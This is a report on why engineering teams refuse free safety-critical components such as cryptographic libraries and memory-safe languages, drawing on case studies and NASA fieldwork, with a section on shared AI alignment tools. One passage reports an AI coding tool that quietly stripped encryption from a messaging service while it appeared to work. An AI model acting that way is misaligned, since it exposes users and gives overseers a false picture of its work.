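# Why engineering teams reject free safety-critical components from outside, and what this predicts for shared AI alignment components

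## What is on offer, and what counts as refusing it

Engineering teams often write their own version of a protective component, or go without one, even when someone else offers a good one for free. A component here means a part made for use in other people's systems, such as a library (ready-made code that a program can call), a programming language or a test tool. It is safety-critical if its failure or absence can cause serious harm, and security failures count. The best-known explanation for these refusals is not-invented-here bias, which means judging knowledge or technology more negatively than its merits justify because it comes from outside. There are competing explanations, and sometimes a team is right to refuse.

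Suppose a team has to encrypt the patient records it stores. If it works in Python, it can install a free library named cryptography and use Fernet, a ready-made recipe. Three short calls make a key, encrypt a record and decrypt it. According to the recipe's documentation, pyca/cryptography's *Fernet (symmetric encryption)*, nobody without the key can read the encrypted record or alter it undetected. The team could instead write its own scheme, but it would then have to choose a cipher, decide how to apply it to records of any length, generate random values, add a check against tampering and design a format to hold all this. The result will probably look fine even if the scheme is weak. The software firm Galois points out in *Actually, You Are Rolling Your Own Crypto* that weakly encrypted data still looks random to the eye, and that no number of test cases would reveal some of the worst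 mistakes.

### Cryptographic libraries

"Writing its own scheme" covers jobs of very different difficulty. The most ambitious is inventing a cipher, the procedure that scrambles data under a secret key. In his blog post *Schneier's Law*, Schneier observes that anyone, from amateur to expert, can create an algorithm they can't break, and that it is a mistake to conclude that nobody else can break it. He quotes Charles Babbage making much the same complaint in 1864.

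A more modest team writes its own code for a published cipher such as AES, the most widely used one. Such code can give the right output on every test and still leak the key. *Doing Crypto* (2014), a post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, lists some of the ways this can happen. An attacker may recover a private key by timing how long the program takes to respond. A programmer may write an instruction to overwrite a key in memory after use, but the compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine) may delete that instruction because nothing reads that memory again.

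Most teams do neither of these things. They call a library's AES and combine the calls themselves, and this goes wrong too. In counter mode, a common way of running AES, the cipher turns the key and a starting value, the IV, into a stream of random-looking bits *k*. The program combines the stream with the message *p* to get the ciphertext *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Now suppose that the program encrypts two messages under the same key and the same IV. Anyone who holds both ciphertexts can compute

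*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*p*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

and the key has dropped out. Whoever can guess one message can read the other, although AES itself is as strong as ever. Nor does plain encryption stop an attacker from making up bogus messages that the application will decrypt, which is why pyca/cryptography's *Symmetric encryption* page steers readers to Fernet before they build anything from the low-level calls. The maintainers keep those calls in a separate layer with the label "hazardous materials".

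In Coding Horror's *The Wrong Level of Abstraction*, a developer admits to this sort of error. The team built its encryption from the low-level functions of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, when it should have used a library. Whether this counts as rejecting a vetted component depends on the level considered, because the team used a vetted cipher but passed over a vetted scheme for applying it.

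The common advice "don't roll your own crypto" has broadened over time, so it does not settle what counts as refusing a component. It began as a warning against inventing ciphers, and OWASP's *Developer Guide*, a standard reference on application security, still warns against custom algorithms that cryptographers have not vetted. Touset's slides, *Crypto Pitfalls* (2013), start with two rules, against inventing algorithms and against inventing protocols (the procedures by which parties exchange encrypted messages). They then add a rule against implementing either, followed by an instruction to use the highest-level abstraction possible. In 2022, after analysts broke a commercial file-encryption product even though it used AES, a standard cipher, Schneier wrote in *Cryptanalysis of ENCSecurity's Encryption Implementation*, "Don't roll your own anything if you can help it".

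Some specialists think the advice has become too broad. Gaynor, the long-time maintainer of a popular library, writes in *Philosophies of Cryptographic Libraries* (2024) that hardly anyone tries to design a rival to AES any more, and that people now often take the advice to forbid designing any part of a cryptographic system. Yet ready-made systems often don't fit what a developer needs, and the bugs in a home-made encrypted cookie are fairly different from the bugs in a home-made cipher. David Adrian's *Roll your own crypto, then smoke it* (2021) describes a podcast debate in which the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda called the advice ineffective gatekeeping that its targets ignore. Adrian himself reads it as a demand for steady review by cryptographers, which leaves ordinary programmers free to write code that calls AES. The Coding Horror team broke the broad rule but kept the original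 one, so a count of "teams that rolled their own" means little unless readers know which rule was applied.

### Memory-safe languages and secure-by-default frameworks

A program in C or C++ can read and write outside the memory allotted to it. If it looks up the five-hundredth item in a list of a hundred, it may well return whatever is stored at that address. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent these errors by default, either by rejecting the code at compile time or by stopping the program when it attempts an invalid access.

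The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let attackers read a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and keys. An attacker sent a short message that overstated its length, and the server replied with as many bytes as the message claimed to contain. Apple's "goto fail" bug of the same year, in which a stray duplicate line made the program skip a signature check, was a different kind of error that memory safety alone does not prevent. *When Security Meets Usability* (2026) classes both as failures of implementation rather than of the underlying algorithms.

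Heartbleed is awkward for anyone who urges teams to adopt shared components, because the bug was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web had sensibly adopted. Two weeks later, Bellovin argued in *Doing Crypto* that most programmers would make at least as many mistakes on their own, so it is better to rely on one shared library and watch it. His argument supports adopting a shared library only if people do watch it.

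Adopting a language takes more work than adopting a library. A team can call a library from one line of an existing program, but to use a new language, it has to write new parts in that language or rewrite old ones. Adoption can also be partial, since Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" and do things there that the compiler would otherwise forbid.

The last software family is secure-by-default frameworks. A framework is the skeleton of an application, which developers fill in, and "secure by default" means that the safe behaviour occurs unless someone deliberately turns it off. For example, if a hostile reader submits a comment containing a small program to an unprotected website, the site inserts it into the page and every visitor's browser runs it. Django, a web framework for Python, prevents this with a template system that automatically replaces the characters that mark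 the start of a program with harmless codes, so visitors just see some odd text. The developer need not know that the attack exists, and has to request the raw text explicitly to get it.

### Shared alignment components

AI developers receive comparable offers. A shared alignment component is a tool, specification, dataset, classifier or method that one party releases to help other AI developers make a model behave as intended or check that it does. A test tool might put a model through several hundred scripted office tasks and record how often it deceives the user. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is software for building such tests. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out what a model should do, for example when a user's request conflicts with the instructions of the business that deployed it. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a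 model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against written principles and rewrites it, and the developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers.

A classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a second model that reads requests and answers and flags the dangerous ones so that the developer can block them. It doesn't change the main model's own dispositions, and if someone removes it the main model will answer as before, so some people would not call it alignment at all. This report includes it because a developer deciding whether to adopt someone else's classifier faces much the same choice as a team considering someone else's encryption library.

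A frontier developer, which trains the most capable models, could use any of these components. An application developer, which builds products on models that others trained, can easily add a classifier or run a test but has much less scope to change how the model is made.

### Free to license, free to use

Most of these components are free to license, but using any of them takes work. A team must do integration work, which is fitting the component into its existing system, and assurance work, which is establishing that the component is safe in that system.

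With Fernet, encryption takes a few lines of code, and most of the effort goes into managing the key. If the hospital team loses the key, it loses the records. If an employee who had access leaves, the team should make a new key, re-encrypt everything under it and retire the old one. The library has a function for this, but somebody must remember to run it. InfoQ's *Application Level Encryption for Software Architects* says, "Encryption is easy, key management is hard". *Cryptographic Right Answers* (2024), published by a security consultancy, first recommends a managed key service, which cloud companies charge for, because it saves time and trouble with keys. It suggests a free library for teams that cannot tolerate the service's delay.

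A component can be wrong for the job. Fernet is unsuitable for very large files, such as an archive of the hospital's scans, because it needs the whole message in memory. The same library now has a recipe for those files, with a limit of four pebibytes according to pyca/cryptography's *Cobblestone (streaming symmetric encryption)* page, but the maintainers added it only in version 50. Orling (2026), in *python3-cryptography{-vectors}: upgrade 49.0.0 -> 50.0.0*, dates that release to 31 July 2026, so a team that turned Fernet down for its scans in June had a good reason.

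Free components also need continuing upkeep. Version 50 was at least the ninth release of the library in seven months. It fixed a security flaw, and Orling counts 298 changes across 202 files since version 49. Some free components lose their maintainers. Valsorda says his firm took over bluemonday, a free tool for removing hostile input from web text, as a "maintainer of last resort".

A free component may also lack independent vetting. The front page of pyca/cryptography states that the library has had no external audit of its code or documentation, so a team that trusts it is relying on the maintainers' competence and on wide use. Wide use is poor evidence, since popular libraries can have serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (2026) reports that two popular free AES libraries, aes-js and pyaes, supply a default IV in counter mode, which invites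 the repeated stream described above and potentially affects thousands of projects. Wright (2026), in *footguns open source and wtf guys seriously*, puts the direct and indirect dependents of aes-js at over 700,000. A team that looked at aes-js and instead wrote its own wrapper around a better library was exercising judgement.

### Five outcomes

Writers on the subject often lump together several things that can happen when a good free component exists. In the case of the hospital team they look like this:

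| Outcome | What the team does | What a scan of its code would find |
|---|---|---|
| Never heard of it | Writes a scheme, or stores plain text, unaware that the library exists | No library |
| Considered and declined | Examines the library and turns it down, for good reasons or bad | No library |
| Nominal adoption | Installs the library, but the records never pass through it | The library among the installed parts |
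| Adoption with misuse | Encrypts the records with the library and leaves the key in the source code | The library in use, and the flaw if the scan looks for it |
| Full adoption | Encrypts the records and looks after the key | The library in use |

Strictly speaking, a team has rejected a component only if it considered the component and declined it. Not-invented-here bias can hardly explain why a team didn't use something it had never heard of, though a team that dislikes outside work may also look for it less.

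Nominal adoption means installing or endorsing a component without letting it do its protective job. Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* describes an extreme case in which an AI coding tool, while building a service meant to send encrypted messages, quietly removed the encryption at one point. The service still appeared to work. After much prompting, the tool began adding Vodozemac, an established encryption library, but never finished, and the only encrypted messages ever sent used the tool's home-made scheme.

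In adoption with misuse, a team runs the component but uses it incorrectly. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) sorts such errors into 14 kinds. One of its examples is Kiali, a management console that shipped with a default key for signing login tokens, which let attackers forge a token and gain administrative access. The component may be partly to blame. *From base cases to backdoors* (2025) notes that a Java programmer who specifies only "AES" gets a default mode that is vulnerable in certain situations. Misuse is common enough that the number of installations is a poor measure of protection. One scan of Android apps, cited in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), found misuse in 88% of them.

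Such counts reveal even less about motive. Suppose that 20 of every 100 teams use a library. If the other 80 never heard of it, publicity might help a good deal. If they all examined it and found that it did not fit, publicity would do nothing, but a better library might help. The scan would produce the same figure in both cases. High uptake is just as hard to interpret. Many of the 700,000 dependents of aes-js never chose it, because it came inside another package. Gaynor also describes a common type of user who doesn't care about security and calls AES only because a business partner's system requires it.

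So the kinds of evidence have to be kept separate. Measurements of code show what teams run. To learn why, researchers have to ask engineers or run experiments. Engineers may give a more flattering reason than the true one, and experiments can isolate a cause but usually involve small tasks with little at stake. Maintainers' impressions are also a doubtful guide, since by Gaynor's account they hear very little from their most typical users and have to infer what those users need.

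## Explanations for refusal and what each predicts

The VDMA, an association of more than 3,100 German engineering firms, once posted six unsolved technical problems to solution providers in the machinery industry. Each problem drew nearly 20 proposals. Hannen, Antons and colleagues (2019) report in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* that many proposals were feasible, but that the member firms adopted none of them and their developers insisted on working out their own solutions.

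Hannen and colleagues attribute this to attitude. They list other reasons a firm might turn down outside knowledge, such as the cost of absorbing it or the risk of an unproven idea, but they don't think these fully explain such uniform refusal. They may be right, but a proposal can solve the stated problem and still be very expensive to fit into an existing machine. A count of refusals, even a hundred out of a hundred, is therefore consistent with several explanations.

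### Attitude bias

An attitude, in the psychologists' sense, is a standing tendency to judge something favourably or unfavourably. Antons and Piller (2015), in *Opening the black box of "not invented here"*, ask what a negative attitude to outside knowledge does for the person who holds it, and they distinguish five functions. The hospital team that turned down a free encryption library could display any of them:

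- **Self-worth (the ego-defensive function).** The team's security expert runs the library down because using it would make the expertise look unnecessary.
- **Values (value-expressive).** An engineer who believes in small hand-made programs refuses a large library on principle. Hannen and colleagues compare an environmentalist who rejects any idea that relies on toxic material.
- **Group belonging (social-adjustive).** The threat is to the group, as when a carmaker's combustion engineers face electric motors.
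- **A stable picture (knowledge).** The engineer already believes that outside code is sloppy, and notices only the reports that confirm it.
- **Rewards (utilitarian).** Building something brings more credit than installing it.

Chen (2020), in *Why do we not listen to outside wisdom and evidence?*, explains the last of these by saying that incentives and recognition often favour creating one's own knowledge over adopting someone else's. If so, an engineer who refuses the library may be judging it accurately and responding sensibly to those rewards. *A call to arms* (2023), a plea for more shared libraries in scientific software, criticises academic careers for rewarding people who write their own implementations. An organisation with this problem should change what it rewards rather than lecture engineers about open-mindedness, which will probably do little.

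*The Influence of Cognitive Biases on Architectural Technical Debt* (2023) offers some evidence of attitude bias among programmers. Its interview participants associated reinvention mainly with young, inexperienced colleagues and with small firms, especially start-ups. The paper attributes reinvention partly to the IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue what one has made oneself. One participant described a colleague who wrote a web framework alone, built it into the company's products and then left, with no documentation and nobody to maintain it. These are accounts of other people's motives, though. The paper also says that such programmers often don't search for existing solutions, so some of them never refused one.

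A general dislike of outside code would also be hard to reconcile with how much of it programmers use. *Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Haefliger, von Krogh and Spaeth, 2008) reports extensive reuse in all six projects studied. Anyone who attributes a refusal to attitude has to explain why the engineers refused that component while willingly using dozens of others.

AI coding agents offer a comparison with human engineers because they can't earn promotions by building things. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined code changes that agents proposed to real projects. The agents' code imported a library in 29.5% of the proposals, but the agents added one that the project didn't already have in only 1.3%. So new components can be rare even where careers and professional pride play no direct part. This is weak evidence about human motives, because most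 small changes need no new library and the agents learned from code that people wrote.

### Integration, assurance and control

Programmers once had to find, download and install every library by hand. Cox (2019) points out in *Our Software Dependency Problem* that published libraries therefore tended to be large, since programmers could write a small one faster than they could install it. Package managers, which fetch and install libraries automatically, then brought this work close to zero. By January 2019, almost a thousand packages on NPM, the main JavaScript collection, directly used a package of eight lines of code. A decline in programmers' pride presumably doesn't explain the change. Habits of sharing code also changed over those years, so we can't isolate the effect of easier installation, but the change is what we would expect if teams refuse outside components because integrating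 them takes too much work.

Automatic installation helps less if the surrounding system is old or unusual. *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026) reports interviews with engineers who use Rust in cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial machines. An engineer at a major carmaker said the team keeps its compiler at one version for stability, but almost all outside packages expect the latest version, so the team spends a lot of time going back to older releases. A robotics engineer said the difficulty was connecting Rust to existing C and C++ code. This explanation predicts that such teams would be just as reluctant to take a component that is hard to integrate from another department of their own firm.

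The same interviews contain some of the best evidence for assurance cost. The car industry's safety standard grades software from QM, the least critical level, to ASIL D, the most critical. An architect at a carmaker said that at QM the team can use any package from Rust's public collection as long as it prepares the result for production. LeVasseur found that at higher levels teams rewrite outside packages, take them in-house or restrict them tightly. One team lead uses them for early prototypes and later tries to remove them from the critical parts. The cost of producing evidence rises with each level, whereas it's hard to see why pride would start at a particular one. The consequences of being blamed also rise, however, so the pattern counts against attitude as the explanation but doesn't distinguish assurance cost from blame.

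From outside, refusal on these grounds can look like not-invented-here bias. In 2006 Cox and Jeff Dean, a colleague at Google, began building a source code search service. They planned to use PCRE, a popular free library for matching patterns in text, until Google's security team told them about its history of memory errors. They considered running the riskiest part in a sandbox. In a speed test, a PCRE-based search tool then ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. They wrote their own version of the risky part, moved to a different free engine for the rest, and finally replaced that as well. Cox is not a neutral judge of his own library, which Google released free as RE2, but he and Dean gave up the outside parts one at a time and gave reasons for doing so.

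Some teams worry more about what a component's maintainer may do later than about the component's current state. In March 2016 the developer of left-pad, another eight-line package, deleted it from NPM. According to Cox, this broke the builds of most users of Node.js, the system NPM serves, many of whom had not known they depended on it. Attackers can also slip malicious code into a trusted package, a danger that Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, traces back to a US Air Force review in the 1970s.

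*A call to arms* argues that careful versioning prevents the loss of control if maintainers keep old functions available for a long migration period. A team can also copy the code into its own program, where no outsider can change it, but must then find and apply security fixes itself. A team that refuses the published library but gladly takes a frozen copy is worried about control, since the code and its origin are the same in both cases. An engineering lead in aerospace told LeVasseur's group, "We must have control of every single line of code." The remark could reflect a fear of outside changes, the demands of certification or distrust of outsiders.

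### Blame, liability and other people's losses

A firm that bought its software could usually complain to the seller or sue. Free software normally comes without a warranty, and the original GNU General Public License, which Cox quotes, left "the entire risk as to the quality and performance" with the user. The team has to explain to its managers why it trusted strangers if a free library fails, or why it ignored the library that everyone else uses if its own code fails. Managers differ in which explanation they forgive, so fear of blame can push a team either to adopt the free library or to write its own code.

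New European laws add to both sides of this calculation. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, expressly including free ones that nobody supplies commercially. The Act is taking effect in stages, and its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A separate product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that the maker of the final product is liable for defects in software it has integrated, while people who develop free software non-commercially are exempt.

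A manufacturer therefore can't recover the loss from a volunteer. But it is equally liable for defects in code it wrote itself, so liability alone gives it no reason to build a component rather than adopt one. The due-diligence duty adds some work to adoption, and the prospect of paying for failures favors whichever option is safer.

Much of the harm from a security failure falls on people other than the team that could have prevented it. Anderson, in *The Threat*, describes this as Alice guarding a system while Bob bears the loss when it fails. *Why Information Security is Hard* gives his main example, fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and fraud became epidemic. American banks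 suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

Anderson adds that companies often choose an obscure security design of their own over a standard, well-tested one because their own design locks customers in. Those customers then get weaker protection. In the hospital example, patients would suffer most if their records leaked, but they have no say in which encryption library the developers choose.

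### Spolsky's defence of building in-house

Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur, defended teams that refuse outside components in *In Defense of Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*, a 2001 post on his blog Joel on Software. While at Microsoft, he had negotiated a plan for custom dialogue boxes in Excel that depended on several other teams. His manager told him that Excel's developers would never accept it, because their motto was to find dependencies and eliminate them. They even had their own C compiler, which produced programs of about half the usual size that ran unchanged on both Macintosh and Intel machines. Spolsky writes that the developers always shipped on time and that their code was consistently good.

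From this he concludes, "If it's a core business function — do it yourself, no matter what." By this rule, a pharmaceutical company should write its own software for drug research and buy its accounting package. A games studio that competes on plot can use someone else's 3D graphics library, but one that competes on graphics should write its own. He reasons that customers pay for what a firm adds, and that a firm that assembles bought parts adds little and has little control.

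The rule favours adoption for the hospital team. The team sells software for managing patients, and encryption is not its core business, just as graphics are not the core business of the studio that competes on plot. Spolsky also makes an exception for firms whose own people are worse than everyone else's, and in cryptography that covers nearly every firm. Excel's developers could see whether they had shipped on time and whether their program ran fast, but a team that writes weak encryption gets no comparable signal, so its success with ordinary code is a poor guide to how good its encryption will be.

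The later history of Spolsky's company complicates his case further. Fog Creek wrote its bug-tracking product in an in-house language called Wasabi. In a 2006 post on Joel on Software, he conceded that the documentation was thin and new programmers might take longer to learn the job, but he still thought a firm might write its own compiler if its problem was unusual and nothing good was on sale. By 2015 the company had retired Wasabi. *Killing Off Wasabi* (2015) quotes Jacob Krall of Fog Creek: "Building an in-house compiler rarely makes sense." It also quotes a former colleague who calls the original decision brilliant because it saved the firm from rewriting years of tested code, but who recalls that much of the work went into maintaining a private version of another piece of free software. Both can be right, since building the compiler may have been less work at the start, and the upkeep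 may have outweighed that saving ten years later.

### Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the system

*Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) argues that engineers can establish that a component is safe only by analysing its effects on the system in which it will run. This gives teams a reason to refuse even a high-quality component. For example, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine killed patients through a software error that had been harmless in the earlier Therac-20, and code from the Ariane 4 rocket behaved unsafely on the different flight path of Ariane 5.

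They also describe a contractor, United Space Alliance, that took satellite-navigation units designed for aircraft and put them in spacecraft. The units had a proven record, so the contractor expected very little adaptation or testing, but the work greatly exceeded its estimates. Some faults had never shown up in aircraft, which fly for minutes or hours, but could appear on much longer space flights. The documentation described how the software worked but often left out why it worked that way, so engineers could not tell which of its assumptions no longer held.

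Writing code is a small part of the work on safety-critical systems. Leveson and Weiss conclude that the cost of rewriting code is insignificant next to the potential cost of revalidating old code in a new setting. Even reuse inside one organisation may not save money. In an experiment at NASA's Goddard centre, the next project reused about 70% of the modules, but reuse then fell so fast that the centre never recovered the extra cost of making them reusable.

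But a part built in-house needs the same analysis. Its builders know their own assumptions, at least until they leave or forget them, but they still have to examine what the part does in the whole system. Leveson and Weiss are also writing about application software, such as the program that steers a particular spacecraft, and say that they are not addressing system software. Leveson's argument applies less to an encryption library than to a steering program, because the library's central guarantee of secrecy is the same in a hospital and in a bank. The argument applies in full to where the key is kept and who may use it, because those depend on the hospital.

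Leveson and Weiss want engineers to reuse specifications, with the design reasons, environmental assumptions and hazard analysis attached, and to generate fresh code from them. Graydon and Bate, who work on safety-critical software, likewise argue that developers get the full benefit of reuse only if they can reuse the safety evidence along with the code. A mobile-robotics engineer in LeVasseur's interviews saw this benefit in practice, saying it was "kind of a breakthrough" to have a safety-qualified Rust compiler to point to, together with the checks that the compiler took over from other tools. Sonair (2026), which makes ultrasonic sensors that stop robots from hitting people, chose Rust before that compiler had its certificate and says that certification counted against the language at the time. So missing evidence is a real drawback, though a keen team will sometimes accept it.

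### A worked comparison

These explanations concern different parts of the same cost-benefit calculation, and a small example shows how they interact. Cost-benefit models of reuse are an old idea, and *Software Reuse*, by Frakes and Terry, includes them in its survey of the field. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any study. They are in engineer-days, and a failure counts as a loss of 1,000.

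| | Adopt the outside part | Build one |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating or writing it | 40 | 50 |
| Checking the outside part | 20 | – |
| Upkeep | 15 | 10 |
| Chance of failure | 2% | 8% |
| Expected loss from failure | 20 | 80 |
| Total cost to everyone | 95 | 140 |

Adoption saves 45 days overall. But the team may bear only a share *s* of any loss, with customers or the public bearing the rest. Adopting then costs the team 75 + 20*s* and building costs it 60 + 80*s*, so it adopts only if

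75 + 20*s* < 60 + 80*s*, that is, if *s* > 0.25.

A team that bears a tenth of the loss compares 77 days with 68 and, without bias or arithmetic error, decides to build its own component.

Suppose the engineers dislike outside code as much as 30 extra days of work. Adopting then feels like 105 + 20*s* days, and the threshold rises to 0.75. Without this dislike, a team that bears half the loss would adopt, because adopting takes 85 days and refusing takes 100. With it, adopting feels like 115 days, so the team refuses. A scan of the code would show the same result for this team as for the unbiased team that bears a tenth of the loss, because both refuse.

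Other explanations change other entries. If a demanding safety standard adds 45 days more to checking the outside part than to checking the home-made one, the two options have equal totals, and if the difference is larger, refusal is best for everyone. Blame can make *s*, the team's share of the loss, depend on which part it chooses. If managers forgive home-made failures, the team might bear half the loss when the outside part fails but only a fifth when its own part fails. Its total is then 85 for the outside part and 76 for its own, so it builds.

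The team also has to estimate the chances of failure. Schneier's observation that anyone can create an algorithm they can't break suggests that the team will underestimate the chance that its own work fails. A team that puts this chance below 3.5%, when the true figure is 8%, will build its own component even if it bears the whole loss. Better information about failure rates would help such a team, but a better installer would not.

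Teams can also go without protection. If an unprotected system has a 20% chance of failure, a team that goes without expects to lose 200*s* days. The unbiased team never builds its own part; it goes without if *s* is below about 0.42 and adopts if *s* is higher. The team with the 30-day dislike goes without below 0.5, builds between 0.5 and 0.75, and adopts above that. On these figures, teams go without protection when enough of the harm falls on others, and they build their own only if they have an attitude bias. This distinction doesn't always hold with other figures. If the unprotected system has a 50% chance of failure, the unbiased team also builds when *s* is between about 0.14 and 0.25.

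### Telling the explanations apart

If more teams adopt a component after it becomes easier to install, that does not prove that installation was the original obstacle. The biased team that bears half the loss compares 115 days for adopting with 100 for the alternative. If someone cuts the integration work from 40 days to 20, the total for adopting falls to 95 and the team adopts, although it dislikes outside code as much as before. Hannen and colleagues similarly distinguish countermeasures that change the attitude from those that leave it alone but weaken its effect on behaviour.

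The causes are also not independent. *The Art of Unix Programming*, in the copy hosted by Linuxtopia, argues that programmers learn over the years not to reuse code because of a combination of technical problems, intellectual-property barriers, politics and ego, until whole firms have "a ferocious Not Invented Here complex". On this account, a bad attitude toward reuse may come from problems that were once real, and could persist after they are gone. A survey that found the attitude would not reveal where it came from.

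Varying one factor while holding the rest fixed helps to tell the explanations apart, for instance by showing engineers the same component with a different label on its origin. For each explanation, the table gives an observation of this kind and the adoption lever (a deliberate change meant to raise uptake) that would follow if the explanation were right. Some of the levers already have advocates. Chen recommends rewarding people who adopt outside knowledge, *What do we have in-common?* (2021) discusses getting employees to see outsiders as members of a shared group, and the Rust Project's *Safety-Critical Rust* plan prioritizes evidence that auditors will accept.

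| Explanation | Observation that would tell it from the others | Lever it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude bias | Engineers rate the same component higher when they believe that a colleague made it | Reward adoption; build a shared identity with the outside makers |
| Integration cost | Engineers also refuse equally awkward parts from inside the firm, and accept either kind once someone else has done the fitting | Adapters, migration tools, components that come already built in |
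| Assurance cost | For the same component, refusals rise with the evidence an assessor demands and fall when the evidence comes with it | Publish reusable safety evidence; pay for audits and certification |
| Loss of control | Engineers accept a copy that they can freeze and alter, and refuse the same code when an outsider controls updates | Long-supported versions, slow removal of old functions, the right to keep a private copy |
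| Blame and liability | Refusals fall when someone else approves the choice or sells a warranty for the same code | Approved lists, warranties, clear rules on who answers for a failure |
| Harm that falls on others | The team skimps on home-made protection too, or goes without, until it has to pay for the losses | Liability, fines, contract terms that return the loss to the team's firm |

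## Field studies of engineers offered outside solutions

In 2009 NASA's Space Life Science Directorate, which works to keep astronauts healthy, posted 14 of its research problems on public websites and invited anyone to solve them. In *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) followed 98 of the directorate's scientists and engineers through the trial and for two years afterwards. Lifshitz-Assaf spent about a week at the site every other month for two years, held 104 interviews and read 94 project documents. Most research on not-invented-here bias relies on asking people about their attitudes, but with this fieldwork Lifshitz-Assaf could also check what became of the solutions.

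### Fourteen problems at NASA

These were the directorate's most important problems that year, ranging from keeping food fresh to protecting crews from radiation. The prizes were $15,000 to $30,000, small compared with the projects' budgets. About 100 NASA professionals kept working on the same problems in the usual way, with their contractors and academic partners. Within three months, more than 3,000 people from 80 countries were working on the problems through the websites. They submitted over 300 solutions.

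NASA specialists graded the submissions against criteria they had published in advance. They judged three problems solved, six partly solved and five unsolved. In-house work produced no major advance on any of the 14 problems in the same period, but NASA projects normally run for three to five years, so the comparison favors the outsiders.

The best result concerned solar storms, which endanger crews and can disable satellites and power grids. Existing methods gave one or two hours' warning and were right about half the time. NASA asked for at least four hours. A semi-retired radio engineer in rural New Hampshire sent in an algorithm that used radio equipment on the ground instead of satellite data. It gave eight hours' warning with 75% accuracy, and NASA's solar physicists found 80 to 85% accuracy when they tested it.

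The grading makes the NASA case more informative than that of the German engineering firms, whose developers also turned down feasible proposals. The NASA professionals who decided whether to use the solutions had also written the problems and judged the answers, so they could hardly claim that the outsiders had misunderstood the task.

Management then called a workshop to plan the next year's problems, and it went badly. One leading scientist called the idea "quite a slap in the face". The head of the innovation team recalled that people took the request for problems as a request to admit what they couldn't do. Colleagues from the same lab, with similar training and length of service, took opposite sides. Some refused to discuss their problems, or offered marginal ones to keep the important ones in the lab.

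The managers next met the lead scientists and engineers one by one. Most of their objections concerned procurement and legal or technical details. According to Lifshitz-Assaf, management solved these problems quickly and easily, but the resistance continued. If such obstacles had been the main reason for refusing, removing them should have persuaded at least some of the objectors. This evidence isn't conclusive, because although the managers had made the websites easier to use, a lab still had to test an outsider's design and build it into its own work.

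Some objections also changed under questioning. A lead scientist, called Peter in the study, argued in meetings that the method cost too much. In an interview, he complained of having to search for a needle in a haystack. When Lifshitz-Assaf asked how many solutions he had evaluated, he said six or seven, then said he thought management eventually wanted to put every problem out in the open. Peter seems to have worried about losing control of his field, and the cost argument was easier to make in front of colleagues.

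### Feigned adoption

Lifshitz-Assaf sorted the professionals by what they did with outside knowledge over the following two years:

| Response | Share | What happened to outside solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the whole research process | 13% | They used the solutions and ran new projects in public |
| Opened parts of it | 30% | They tested the solutions like in-house work and used those that passed |
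| Feigned adoption | 22% | They welcomed the solutions in public and then left them untested |
| Refused openly | 11% | They left the solutions untested and argued against the method |

At NASA, 43% opened their work to outsiders, 33% protected it, and the rest had little to do with the trial. The largest group therefore contradicted earlier theories of the professions, which had predicted that experts would reject outsiders' solutions. Those who opened up still didn't accept everything. One of these engineers turned down an outside gadget that met no technical need and pursued another that did.

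The people who feigned adoption praised the method and posted problems of their own. But they chose peripheral projects, or created them for the purpose, and did nothing with the answers. In one lab, the lead scientists received relevant solutions while other members didn't know the lab was taking part. Another lead scientist told Lifshitz-Assaf he couldn't remember where he had put a solution.

This nominal adoption was twice as common as open refusal, and hard to detect. Lifshitz-Assaf at first mistook these people for adopters, and learned otherwise only by tracing what each project did with the knowledge it received. In a survey of who was using the method, 65% of the professionals might have counted as users, and about a third of those would have been pretending.

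One lead scientist explained that the lab had to do "this innovation thing" but had little time for it, so it quickly picked something and returned to the 12 other things it was working on. Pressure from above to show participation can produce this result even among people who have nothing against outsiders.

### Job history and professional identity

Age, gender, education, rank, length of service, patents and publications did not explain who opened up to outside solutions. Nor did people's success in finding solutions through the websites, which is evidence against the idea that the refusals tracked merit. NASA's rewards favoured people who solved problems themselves, and this may have made everyone more reluctant. But the rewards were similar across the units and didn't change during the study, so they can't explain why only some people opened up.

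People who had moved sideways between projects, units and disciplines were more likely to open their work to outsiders than people who had risen within one of them. Lifshitz-Assaf attributes this to professional identity. NASA's engineers thought of themselves as problem solvers, and some wore T-shirts that read "I am an innovator". Under the new method, they posed the problems and strangers solved them. In Antons and Piller's terms, a negative attitude toward outside solutions would have protected the engineers' self-worth.

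Those who adopted the method began calling themselves "solution seekers". In 2012, astronauts on the International Space Station urgently needed a medical device to track a health risk. The engineer responsible spent a weekend searching online and found a physician who had built one in a garage. The device passed her tests, and colleagues often retold the story, praising her for searching resourcefully rather than for solving the problem herself.

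The identity explanation is plausible but hard to test with this evidence. One researcher used the same meetings and interviews to judge both whether people had changed their identity and whether they had opened their work to outsiders. The study describes the two changes as reinforcing each other. Someone who starts using outsiders' solutions will naturally start to describe the job as finding solutions.

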